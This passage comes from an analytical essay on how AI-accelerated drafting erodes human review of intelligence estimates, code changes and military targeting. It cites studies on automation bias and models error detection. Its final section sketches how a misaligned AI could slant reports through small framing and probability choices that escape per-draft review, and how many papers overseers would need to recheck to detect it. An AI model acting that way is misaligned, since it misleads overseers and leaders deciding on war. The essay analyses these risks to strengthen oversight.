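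The probability *p* is an intelligence judgment. Suppose a machine-written draft gives a 40 percent chance that Country X will wait, and review would have raised this to 60 percent. A neighbour that relies on the draft attacks when the reviewed figure would have led it to hold off. The White House's claim that Iran would have attacked first in 2026 was in effect a judgment about *p*.

Using AI can also make a rival's intentions harder to read. When Chivvis and Kavanagh asked their experts to suppose that China had taken humans out of part of its decision-making, the experts struggled to tell whether a Chinese move reflected a human decision or came from a machine. The article also cites an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when it involved an adversary's AI-enabled weapon than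 when it involved only a human operator.

Some defence writers see the pressure on rivals as something to exploit. In a National Defense University essay, *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that the side that decides faster will have a decisive advantage. She writes that AI can speed up commitment in ways that restrict an adversary's responses and "compress opportunities for political intervention". She wants a human in the loop for "commitment-sensitive decisions" because this gives legal clarity and control over escalation. But if both sides followed her advice on speed, each would have more reason to expect that the other won't wait.

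The game leaves out talks, repeated encounters and the chance that a government misjudges its own payoffs, among other things. It also fits some crises better than others. Two neighbours that could destroy each other's missiles in a surprise attack are close to the dangerous version of the game. The United States can usually survive a first attack from a smaller state, so its presidents have less to lose by waiting for review.

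### More output and the same reviewers

Faster drafting can use up reviewers' time even when deadlines stay the same, because officials order more drafts. Software companies faced this problem before intelligence agencies did, and they keep records of it. Programmers submit each change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reads before the change becomes part of the product.

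He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within twelve months. The engineers reached the goal in the tenth month. By then the company's total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many changes to read.

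| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. If the percentages and the volume use the same starting months, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39), so total human review grew. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). On these figures, some of the time saved went to review, but the average change got less review than before.

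The decline happened because reviewers had too much to read, and late in the period the company also began to approve some changes automatically. Misplaced trust in AI doesn't seem to have been the cause. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human reviewer. They also drew about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to acceptance.

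The quality figures are more reassuring. The revert rate, the share of changes later undone, stayed roughly flat, falling slightly. Much of the old review may have caught little, in which case agencies could also lose some review without harm. Or reverts may be a poor measure of quality. He and colleagues point out that reverts miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, that staff may have labelled safer changes as AI-written, and that a rising volume of changes dilutes the rate. They find no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out some harm. They also regard the company, with its unlimited budget for AI tools, as an unusually favourable case for AI.

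Evidence from public software projects is mixed in a similar way. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61 percent of about 33,600 changes that AI agents submitted to popular projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may have looked without commenting. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, typically by 8 percentage points, but weighting by contributor removed the gap. Among "fleet operators", a category with an especially low review rate, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to 40 percent in projects that stayed active throughout, and to under 30 percent overall. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds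 of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

Thin review is more dangerous in intelligence agencies than in software companies. A programmer who finds a faulty change can often undo it the same afternoon, which is why a company can let a third of its changes through unread, but nobody can undo an invasion. However, an estimate on war gets far more attention than one software change among thousands. Those changes are more like the routine papers that estimates draw on. The 2002 Iraq estimate built on twelve earlier products. If AI multiplies such papers while the number of reviewers stays the same, the archive will hold more unchecked claims when a crisis starts.

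### Who is left to review

Extra days for review help little without people to use them. Suppose ten reviewers each give three hours a day to an estimate. In 7 days they put in 210 hours. If AI stretches review to 19.6 days, four of them can put in 235 hours, so the agencies could lose six of the ten and still do more checking. But if the deadline moves up to day 8.4, leaving 7 days for review, the same four put in only 84 hours. Reviewers also aren't interchangeable. Four people with plenty of time won't know that Country X practises fuelling every April if the analyst who knew it has left.

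The body that coordinates U.S. estimates has lost many such people. The ODNI, which houses the NIC, had about 2,000 employees in January 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, planned to cut this to around 1,300, and it was near that number when she left in June 2026. Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in national security, then became acting director. *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (CBS News) reported that within days he dismissed six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them. *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the office had also put a senior official on leave. By July the office was little more than half its former size.

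The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* describes a "wholesale hollowing out" of the NIC. About 20 people, including the senior officers in charge of analysis on Russia, China and Europe, had left, some by choice. The official who oversaw the council was on administrative leave. The article doesn't mention red-team units, so it is unclear whether they shrank too.

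AI was not among the public reasons for these cuts. Gabbard and the Senate intelligence committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, argued that the office had become bloated and had drifted from its original purpose. President Trump has also long distrusted the agencies' analysts. Pulte said in July that U.S. intelligence was working "more efficiently and effectively than ever before". A smaller office has some merit, since each extra layer of approval adds waiting time, and staff who return to the CIA can still comment on drafts from there. But they then speak for the CIA in coordination meetings, and the NIC has fewer people to run those meetings and make sure that every agency's objection gets a fair hearing.

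The effect on joint analysis is in dispute. A Reuters investigation, summarized in RadarOnline's *Intelligence Rift Deepens Under Trump as CIA Stops Co-Authoring Reports* (2026), cited five current and former officials who said that none of the NIC's recent assessments had focused on the Iran war. Two people said that the council's overall output had slowed, but an ODNI official said that output remained close to historical levels. Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, which excerpts the investigation, reports that the White House was meanwhile weighing whether to resume strikes on Iran after the November midterm elections. The war was eight months old by then, so a shortage of time can't explain why no recent joint assessment had focused on it.

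The cuts may be partly temporary. Jay Clayton, who became director in August, wants the office to return to traditional work such as coordinating the agencies, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*. In early November he was asking some former staff to return, according to NBC News reporting cited in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Some may have found other work, and experienced officers for Russia or China are hard to replace.

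### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Targeting offers the most direct evidence of what militaries do with the time AI saves. In the Gaza war, Israel used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to produce targets for intelligence staff to verify. Lavender held information on thousands of Palestinians, and Gospel analysed buildings and terrain. In *AI at war in Iran*, an article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Harding relays reports that these staff sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, told him that Lavender had made errors in 10 percent of cases.

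The Israeli military denies that machines chose its targets. In a statement that Chatham House quotes, it said that "information systems are merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The statement gives no figure for how long analysts spend on each target, so it is compatible with the reports of 20-second checks. Those reports describe what happened at times, which was not necessarily the usual practice. Neither side's account includes records that an outsider could examine.

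If the reports are right, one person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 in an hour. At Amaral's error rate, 18 of those approvals would be wrong unless the check caught the errors. Very little of the time the software saved would then have gone to checking. Noah Sylvia, a specialist at RUSI, told Harding that he expected American targeting to involve more human work than this, and he attributed part of the difference to Israel's high tolerance for civilian casualties. How carefully people check a machine's suggestions therefore depends on what their commanders will accept as well as on the time available.

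### The Iran strikes and the school in Minab

U.S. forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, according to Pigman's *AI at war* (2026). Klare gives the White House's total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures show how much material the checkers had to cover, but not how long anyone spent on each target, because planners could have checked the first day's list weeks earlier.

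On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The building stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main U.S. targeting database still listed it as a military site. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry described their findings to Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

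According to these officials, staff in past wars spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Palantir's Maven Smart System cut much of this work to several minutes. Staff could have used the hours saved to look at a recent picture of each site. But the administration demanded an overwhelming first blow, and its order shortened the time for settling the target list. Some staff at U.S. Central Command also expected Maven to flag outdated information, though the officials didn't know why.

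The command could also have asked for a review by its civilian-harm specialists, who map the people and buildings around a target and look for safer ways to strike it. This review was optional but had become routine in recent years. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams across the Pentagon by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of the specialists looked at the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them. The officials couldn't say whether the specialists would have raised the alarm.

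Commercial satellite images showed new walls between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that The New York Times found targeting staff had used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. That finding seems inconsistent with the commercial images, which show a playground at about the same date. Either way, a few minutes spent checking a current photograph would probably have been enough to identify the school.

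How much AI contributed remains unconfirmed. In March officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and they blamed "human error in wartime". Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The later account of over-reliance on Maven comes from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon hasn't published the inquiry's report. In mid-October Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until at least after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, while the Pentagon described the investigation as still open. These accounts can all be true if some people left a wrong entry in a database and others assumed that the software would catch it, when it had no such function. A person familiar with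 the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir has since added a check that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and has already caught some anomalies.

Minab is poor evidence about how presidents decide on war, because a photograph can show that a building is a school but not what a government intends. Agency heads who sign an estimate for the president have more reason to read it closely than an officer has to study the nine-hundredth target of the day. A military commander facing live missiles has better reason to hurry than a White House that has chosen its own date.

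The order in which the checks disappeared is more likely to carry over. The leader's timetable used up the time the software saved, and planners skipped the review that nobody required. Red-teaming an estimate is just as optional, so a manager with three days to deliver a finished draft could skip it too.

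## What hurried reviewers miss

Planners skipped an optional review before the strike on Minab, and nobody can be certain that the review would have saved the school. The argument's third premise is a similar claim about estimates, that the lost review would have caught serious errors. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by giving analysts the same draft estimate and different amounts of time to check it. In the closest experiments, people see a machine's advice for seconds or minutes, and researchers count how often they notice that it is wrong. The evidence on red-teaming and coordination consists of a few laboratory studies and cases such as the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme.

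### Checking a machine's advice against the clock

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. An AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could change their own answer, and did so 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, people who knew a little about AI switched most often, about 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those who knew least and 16 percent for those who knew most. These figures include switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the overall influence of the advice, not just automation bias.

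Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

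The cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, while the public got 52 percent right, hardly better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues think military training and familiarity with AI probably explain the cadets' resistance, but they can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and had more experience with AI.

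*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this probably overstates their distrust of the AI. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so rejecting correct advice in 45 percent of all trials would mean rejecting nearly all of it. The figure seems to include participants who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

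The cadets were more sensitive than the public to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5 percent of trials when they read that it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. A reviewer's trust in a machine draft may likewise depend on what the agency has told her about the software.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of haste, because the time limit changed together with how much of the aircraft participants could see. Limits of a few seconds are also closer to the reported 20-second checks of targets in Gaza than to days of coordination. (Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably incorrect and attribute the errors to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted.)

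*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did vary time on its own. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate beside them. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

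The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown. But Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI moved an expert's estimate across 25 percent, a threshold for some genetic tests. It corrected 29 wrong judgments and made 38 right ones wrong, the latter in 7 percent of the 560 cases.

The countdown didn't change how often this happened, with 19 spoiled judgments in each half. But the resulting errors were larger under the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the truth instead of 19.4. The experts also gave the AI's estimate somewhat more weight when hurried. Nineteen cases are too few to settle the matter, and some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks without any AI. If the pattern is real, hurried reviewers would accept bad judgments about as often as unhurried reviewers,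 but end up further from the truth.

### The answer people see first

Time pressure doesn't always make people rely more on AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier experiments that seem to contradict one another. In one, participants saw an AI's prediction first, and those with more time moved further away from it when it was wrong. In another, participants decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both cases, people in a hurry stayed close to the answer they had started with.

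An analyst who drafts her own estimate forms a view before anyone offers her advice. A reviewer who opens an AI-written draft sees the AI's estimate before she has formed her own, and if she has little time she will probably stay near it. Coordinators in other agencies have always faced this problem with other people's drafts, and with AI the analyst responsible for the draft may face it too.

Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured patients and a limited time to decide whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Although the AI's recommendations were occasionally wrong, the clinicians decided correctly more often with its information and recommendations than without AI, and they took no longer. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already begun to decide, so some used it to check their own reasoning.

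In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who deliberated longer were better at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Telling participants that the decision was important made no significant difference, and if anything they deferred to wrong advice slightly more. A president's staff therefore can't assume that reviewers will resist a bad draft simply because war is at stake. Money helped somewhat in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where participants who stood to gain from a correct answer overrode wrong advice more often. They were still less willing than people without AI advice to admit ignorance, which intelligence reviewers often need to do.

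### What is on the page and what is missing

Reviewers do best when they know the facts independently of the draft. Software that turns a doctor's speech into a medical note makes many mistakes, but the doctor can catch them because she was in the room. According to a review article, *For the record*, clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. In a simulation of related software, editing one note took four and a half minutes on average. The linguist who heard the call about "fuel" in Country X is in a similar position because she can compare the draft with the recording.

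Reviewers do much worse when the only evidence is open to interpretation and they have come to trust the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists rated only 45.5 percent of the images correctly, compared with about 82 percent when they were right. The least experienced rated 19.8 percent correctly, compared with 79.7 percent. An AI in a hospital would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, so these rates are a poor guide to how many patients would be harmed, but the experiment shows that experts can give up a judgment they are trained to make.

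The pathologists deferred to the AI far less often than the radiologists did, even under a countdown, possibly because the radiologists had just watched it get ten answers right in a row. Reviewers would have the same reason to relax before a crisis if their drafting tool had written months of sound routine papers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the strength of automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

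Omissions are harder to catch than mistakes. An earlier study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that physicians who reviewed notes without the source document noticed only about a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had introduced. The coordinators of the 2002 Iraq estimate likewise never saw the cables on Curveball. More time with the same draft would help little, because the draft contains no sign of what is missing. These experiments may also overstate how well reviewers do, since planted errors tend to be easier to find than natural ones.

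Well-written explanations can make reviewers more likely to accept wrong judgments. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied more on an AI's predictions when they came with a written explanation. Much of the increase came on trials where the prediction was wrong, so accuracy did not improve. Intelligence estimates consist largely of written explanation, and software can now produce fluent explanations for wrong judgments as easily as for right ones.

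Agreement between AIs has a similar effect. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in only 1.7 percent of cases, and they more often failed to take good advice. The rate of switching to a wrong answer rose above 10 percent when two AIs agreed on it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that unanimous advice from several AIs led people to conform, and that a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to do so. This finding modestly supports the idea behind red-teaming, that someone should argue the other side even if most of the evidence is against it.

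### Whether review improves intelligence judgments

Losing the review that produces finished intelligence matters because that intelligence can be better than guesswork. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened. The analysts were good at telling events that would happen from events that would not. Their main fault was giving probabilities closer to 50% than their record justified, especially on questions that mattered more for policy.

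These results are reassuring about finished reports, but they can't show how much review contributed, because Mandel and Barnes scored the forecasts that readers received and had no unreviewed drafts for comparison. Most of the forecasts also concerned ordinary questions with a clear outcome, whereas an estimate before a war may depend on a weapons programme that the adversary is hiding. The underconfidence could come from agencies settling on cautious wording that nobody objects to during coordination, or from analysts hedging before any reviewer sees the text.

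Experiments have given only weak support to one popular checking method. In the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, an analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks the evidence inconsistent with each, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or to work as they liked on a problem with a known answer. The analysts trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The method had mixed effects on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

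Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported that analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate than those who didn't. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61 percent. A computer can do this in less than a second, so there would be time for it even with a one-day deadline, provided that several analysts had first written down their own probabilities. However, the task was artificial and the analysts all had the same complete evidence, which is rare in a crisis.

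The evidence on devil's advocates is mixed. Charles Schwenk (1990) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that simply followed an expert's recommendation. But Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) found that people who really held the minority view prompted their groups to produce more and better ideas than assigned advocates did. Listeners may discount an objection when they know the speaker is playing a part. The 2001 experiment measured ideas, not correct decisions, but it suggests that ten days of assigned red-teaming may be worth less than one meeting with the Energy Department's tube specialists, whose objections were sincere.

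Coordination includes such people in the discussion, but it can also weaken their influence on the text. Suppose five agencies think there is an 80 percent chance that Country X will attack and a sixth, which has the best source, thinks the chance is 20 percent. The average is 70 percent, so the president reads "likely", the same word that describes the majority's view. If the sixth agency is right, coordination has moved the estimate ten points closer to the correct one but hidden the judgment that might have prevented a war. In 2002 the phrase "most agencies believe" similarly obscured the Energy Department's doubts about the tubes.

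A dissent printed next to the key judgment avoids this problem, but dissenters need time to write their case and check where it appears, as the misplaced uranium dissent showed in 2002. Cutting coordination would therefore not free dissenters from pressure to agree. A hurried manager would more likely keep the majority's text and drop the argument about it.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

Delay did change a judgment in the 2007 Iran estimate. According to *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton 2013), a monograph for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, the NIC decided in late 2006 to update its view of Iran's nuclear programme. Counting from then, the work took about a year, although other accounts give seventeen months. Some members of Congress feared that the administration was preparing for war with Iran, and Congress used the defence authorization act for the 2007 fiscal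 year to demand an estimate.

The agencies went through several rounds of coordination, each lasting several days. In early June 2007 the next-to-last draft reached Thomas Fingar, the NIC's chairman, and the only step left was approval by the agency heads. The draft's judgments were essentially those of 2005, including that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons despite its denials.

Then new intelligence from a years-long collection effort halted the process. Fingar wrote that the analysts did not know exactly what they had at first because nobody had evaluated it. The people waiting for the estimate were unhappy about the delay. Over the next several weeks, Fingar and Vann Van Diepen, the officer in charge of the estimate, met with several members of Congress.

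The team reassessed the old and new information in light of each other. It was especially worried that Iran had planted the new material and repeatedly checked for signs of this. The finished estimate had 1,500 source notes, and an annex set out other hypotheses about what the information might mean. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, had Fingar and Van Diepen in his office for several afternoons and told them to "prove it". Fingar also asked the staff responsible for analytic standards to review the draft independently.

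The agency heads met on 27 November, a few days before the date the Director of National Intelligence had promised Congress. They approved a new opening judgment, made with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. The next, made with moderate to high confidence, was that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop such weapons. The president heard the results on 28 November, and the estimate went to Congress and the executive branch on 1 December. Senior intelligence officials repeated the main findings through early 2012, and Treverton writes that later information tended to confirm them.

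If Congress had insisted on delivery in June, it would have received the old judgment. But this only partly supports the third premise. Several rounds of coordination had missed the error because the evidence that exposed it had not yet arrived or been understood. The extra months of review established whether the agencies could trust that evidence. With a week to decide, the agency heads might have dismissed it as Iranian deception, or accepted it without the checks that later allowed them to defend it. AI might have translated and compared the new material much faster, but Hayden's afternoons of questioning would have been harder to shorten.

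The same careful review missed a problem that outsiders saw at once. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" did not include Iran's declared uranium enrichment, which was the main target of American sanctions policy. The agency heads knew this, and they had decided at the start of their meeting to keep the text secret. President Bush released the key judgments anyway on 3 December because he expected them to leak. Readers took the first sentence of the judgments to mean that the danger had passed. Iran's president declared a "great victory", and Bush wrote that momentum for new sanctions faded.

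Treverton finds it hard to imagine that intelligence officials did not foresee this effect. Fingar says they worried about a leak and tried to provide context. Either way, people who all understood the subject checked the sentence for months and left it in, while a reader new to the subject might have asked within minutes what "halted" covered. Leading with the change in judgment also followed the professional standards of the time, which required analysts to point out changes in their assessments. Another week of review by the same people would probably not have changed the sentence.

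### How many errors extra hours would catch

Suppose a draft contains a serious error that reviewers could find with the information they have. In a simple model, the chance that they find it within *t* hours of review is 1 − e^(−t/24). Each hour catches the same share of the remaining errors, and an error takes 24 hours to find on average. That average is an assumption, since nobody has measured it for intelligence estimates.

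Some serious errors rest on assumptions that all the reviewers share, as in 2002, and extra time doesn't help reviewers find them. If 60 percent of serious errors are of this kind, reviewers can find at most 40 percent, however long they have.

| Hours of review | Findable errors caught | All serious errors caught, if 60% rest on shared assumptions | All serious errors caught, if 40% do |
|---|---|---|---|
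| 8 | 28% | 11% | 17% |
| 24 | 63% | 25% | 38% |
| 72 | 95% | 38% | 57% |

If reviewers would miss 60 percent of errors however much time they had, three full days of review would catch 38 percent of serious errors. Reducing that 60 percent to 40 first, for instance by bringing in an outsider or ordering a search for contrary evidence, would let them catch the same share in one day.

Under the same model, a reviewer in the 21-day example who gives three hours a day has 21 hours in the original seven days of review, and would catch 58 percent of findable errors, or 23 percent of all serious ones. If the White House wants the estimate on day 3, she has less than five hours and catches 7 percent of all serious errors. If the deadline stays at day 21 and she gets all the time that AI saved, she has about 59 hours and catches 37 percent. The premise holds in this example, since her catch rate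 on the rushed schedule is 16 percentage points lower than on the original one and 30 points lower than with all the time AI saved. But even with 59 hours, she misses more than six in ten serious errors.

Review can also spoil a sound draft, as the pathologists' AI spoiled some sound judgments. Suppose 20 drafts in 100 contain a serious error, and reviewers wrongly overturn 5 percent of the other 80, or 4 drafts. If review can't catch 60 percent of the errors, a day of review corrects about 5 drafts and eight hours correct about 2. A quick review could then do more harm than good. Hurried reviewers would probably make fewer changes of both kinds, though, so the real balance might be better.

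The model also assumes that reviewers use their hours to check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which uses a similar detection curve, reviewers who believed a drafter made errors 3 percent of the time, when the true rate was 30 percent, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of the misinformed reviewers' briefs and in none of the others.

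The misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to an average of 135 minutes of later repair. The reviewers in this test appear to have been AI models, so the rates may not carry over to people. But the West Point cadets also adjusted their trust based on what they had read about the adviser. If reviewers believe that machine drafts are nearly always right, they may not spend more hours checking even when they have extra days.

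If Mandel and Barnes's Canadian forecasts are a guide, serious errors are also rare, and people searching for something rare tend to overlook it. *Counting the Bandages* could not test this effect. To replace the assumed 24 hours with a measured figure, an agency would have to time its reviewers and record what they find, because people are poor judges of their own speed. Software developers in a study by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, misjudged how much AI had sped them up by about 40 percentage points.

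### When another hour is worth the delay

Waiting is risky because the threat may be real. Let *P* be the chance that the draft contains a serious error that reviewers could find, and *L* the harm from a war begun by mistake. After *t* hours of review, the value of one more hour is P × L × (e^(−t/24) − e^(−(t+1)/24)), which is the chance that this hour exposes the error multiplied by the harm that would be prevented. Leaders should wait as long as this value exceeds the harm from an hour's delay.

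If *P* is 20 percent and *L* is 1,000 units, the results are:

| Hour of review | Chance that it catches a findable error | Value of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.1% | 8.2 units |
| 25th | 1.5% | 3.0 units |
| 49th | 0.6% | 1.1 units |
| 73rd | 0.2% | 0.4 units |

The 25th hour of review is worth about 3 units. If a real attack by Country X would also do 1,000 units of harm, that hour is worthwhile as long as the delay raises the chance that the attack succeeds by less than 0.3 percentage points. If each hour of delay does 1 unit of harm, review should last about 51 hours. If each hour does 10 units of harm, no review is worthwhile, because even the first hour is worth only 8.2 units.

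The 20 percent covers only findable errors. If it were the chance of any serious error, and 60 percent of such errors rested on shared assumptions, the 25th hour would be worth only 1.2 units. The rule leaves out evidence that arrives during the wait, which was the main benefit of the delay in 2007. It also leaves out the chance that leaders will change their minds about the plan, as Kennedy did in 1962. These omissions probably make it undervalue waiting.

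The harm from delay usually changes from hour to hour. When an adversary sets the deadline, delay does little harm until shortly before it, so reviewers should work until then. When a leader sets the deadline, delay may do almost no harm at any point, and under the rule reviewers should take several days.

If the leader would act on a correction only one time in ten, the 25th hour is worth 0.3 units, and even the first hour is worth less than 1 unit.

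## How short review affects the chance of catching a misaligned AI

In the catch-rate model, every hour of review finds some errors. This suits a wrong date or a missing caveat better than an AI system whose analysis *leans*, with errors that tend to point the same way, for instance towards overstating the danger from Country X. The lean could come from training data, a developer's choice, or unintended aims, as in a misaligned AI. Reviewers can notice the lean without knowing its cause, but they have to compare many papers or go back to the raw evidence, and both take longer than reading a draft.

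Nobody has publicly documented a case in which a misaligned AI slanted a decision to go to war. This is only mildly reassuring, because the CIA announced its first AI-generated report in April 2026, so there has been little opportunity for such a case, and the records that could reveal a slant are mostly classified. The published reconstructions of Trump's decision to attack Iran describe people persuading him. The dispute about AI's part in the Minab strike concerns an outdated database entry, not a slanted analysis.

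### A mistake in one paper and a lean across many

Suppose a draft puts twelve tanker trucks at Country X's missile base and the photograph shows eight. A reviewer with the photograph can catch the error in a minute. Over a year of papers on Country X, some random mistakes will also overstate the threat and others will understate it, so they will partly cancel.

A misaligned AI might instead slant its reports through small choices. For example, in April it translates an ambiguous phrase as a threat and puts the milder reading in a footnote. In June it describes the fuelling on page one and the annual exercise on page nine. In August it puts the chance of attack at 60 percent, when an analyst with the same evidence would have said 50. A careful person could have made any of these choices. A reviewer who objected to one of them would probably get a small change in wording, but the next paper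 would be slanted too.

People produce leans too. The one-sided edits in the 2002 white paper on Iraq showed only in a comparison with the classified estimate.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison for AI summaries. Four language models summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and another model classified the tone of each original and each summary. One of the four, GPT-3.5-turbo, changed the tone of 11.2 percent of the interviews from negative to neutral and 8.6 percent from neutral to negative, so most of these changes cancelled out. It changed 7.4 percent of the product reviews from positive to neutral and only 2.6 percent from neutral to positive, so these changes leaned away from positive. A reader could not have distinguished the two patterns from a single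 summary. The models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current software.

Ordinary review doesn't compare many drafts with the raw material, because coordination and source checks deal with one draft at a time. A manager with three days would drop that comparison first, since it takes the longest and no rule requires it before delivery. The official who examines finished products for the DNI reviews many papers and might notice a slant in the AI's drafts over several months, but not in time for a crisis.

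### How many papers a reviewer would have to check

A rough calculation shows how much reviewing it takes to detect a lean in the software's probabilities. Suppose a reviewer rereads the raw evidence behind each paper and writes down her own probability before she looks at the draft's. The two numbers will differ even if the software has no lean, because reasonable people read evidence differently. If these differences have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, their average over *n* papers has a standard error of 15/√n. By the usual rule of thumb, a lean stands out from chance when it is at least twice the standard error, so detecting a lean of *b* points takes (30/b)² papers. That is 9 papers for a 10-point lean and 36 for a 5-point lean.

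If rereading the evidence behind one paper takes six hours, the reviewer in the 21-day example, who gives three hours a day, could do the following:

| Schedule | Her hours | Papers she can reread | Smallest lean that would stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI, due on day 3 | under 5 | 0 | none |
| Without AI, due on day 21 | 21 | 3 | about 17 points |
| With AI, due on day 21 | about 59 | 9 | 10 points |

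These figures are optimistic because they assume that she does nothing else and has the raw evidence at hand. She would still miss a lean exactly at the threshold about half the time. A ten-point lean is enough to change "roughly even chance" to "likely" in what the president reads, and even on the longest schedule she would only just catch a lean of that size.

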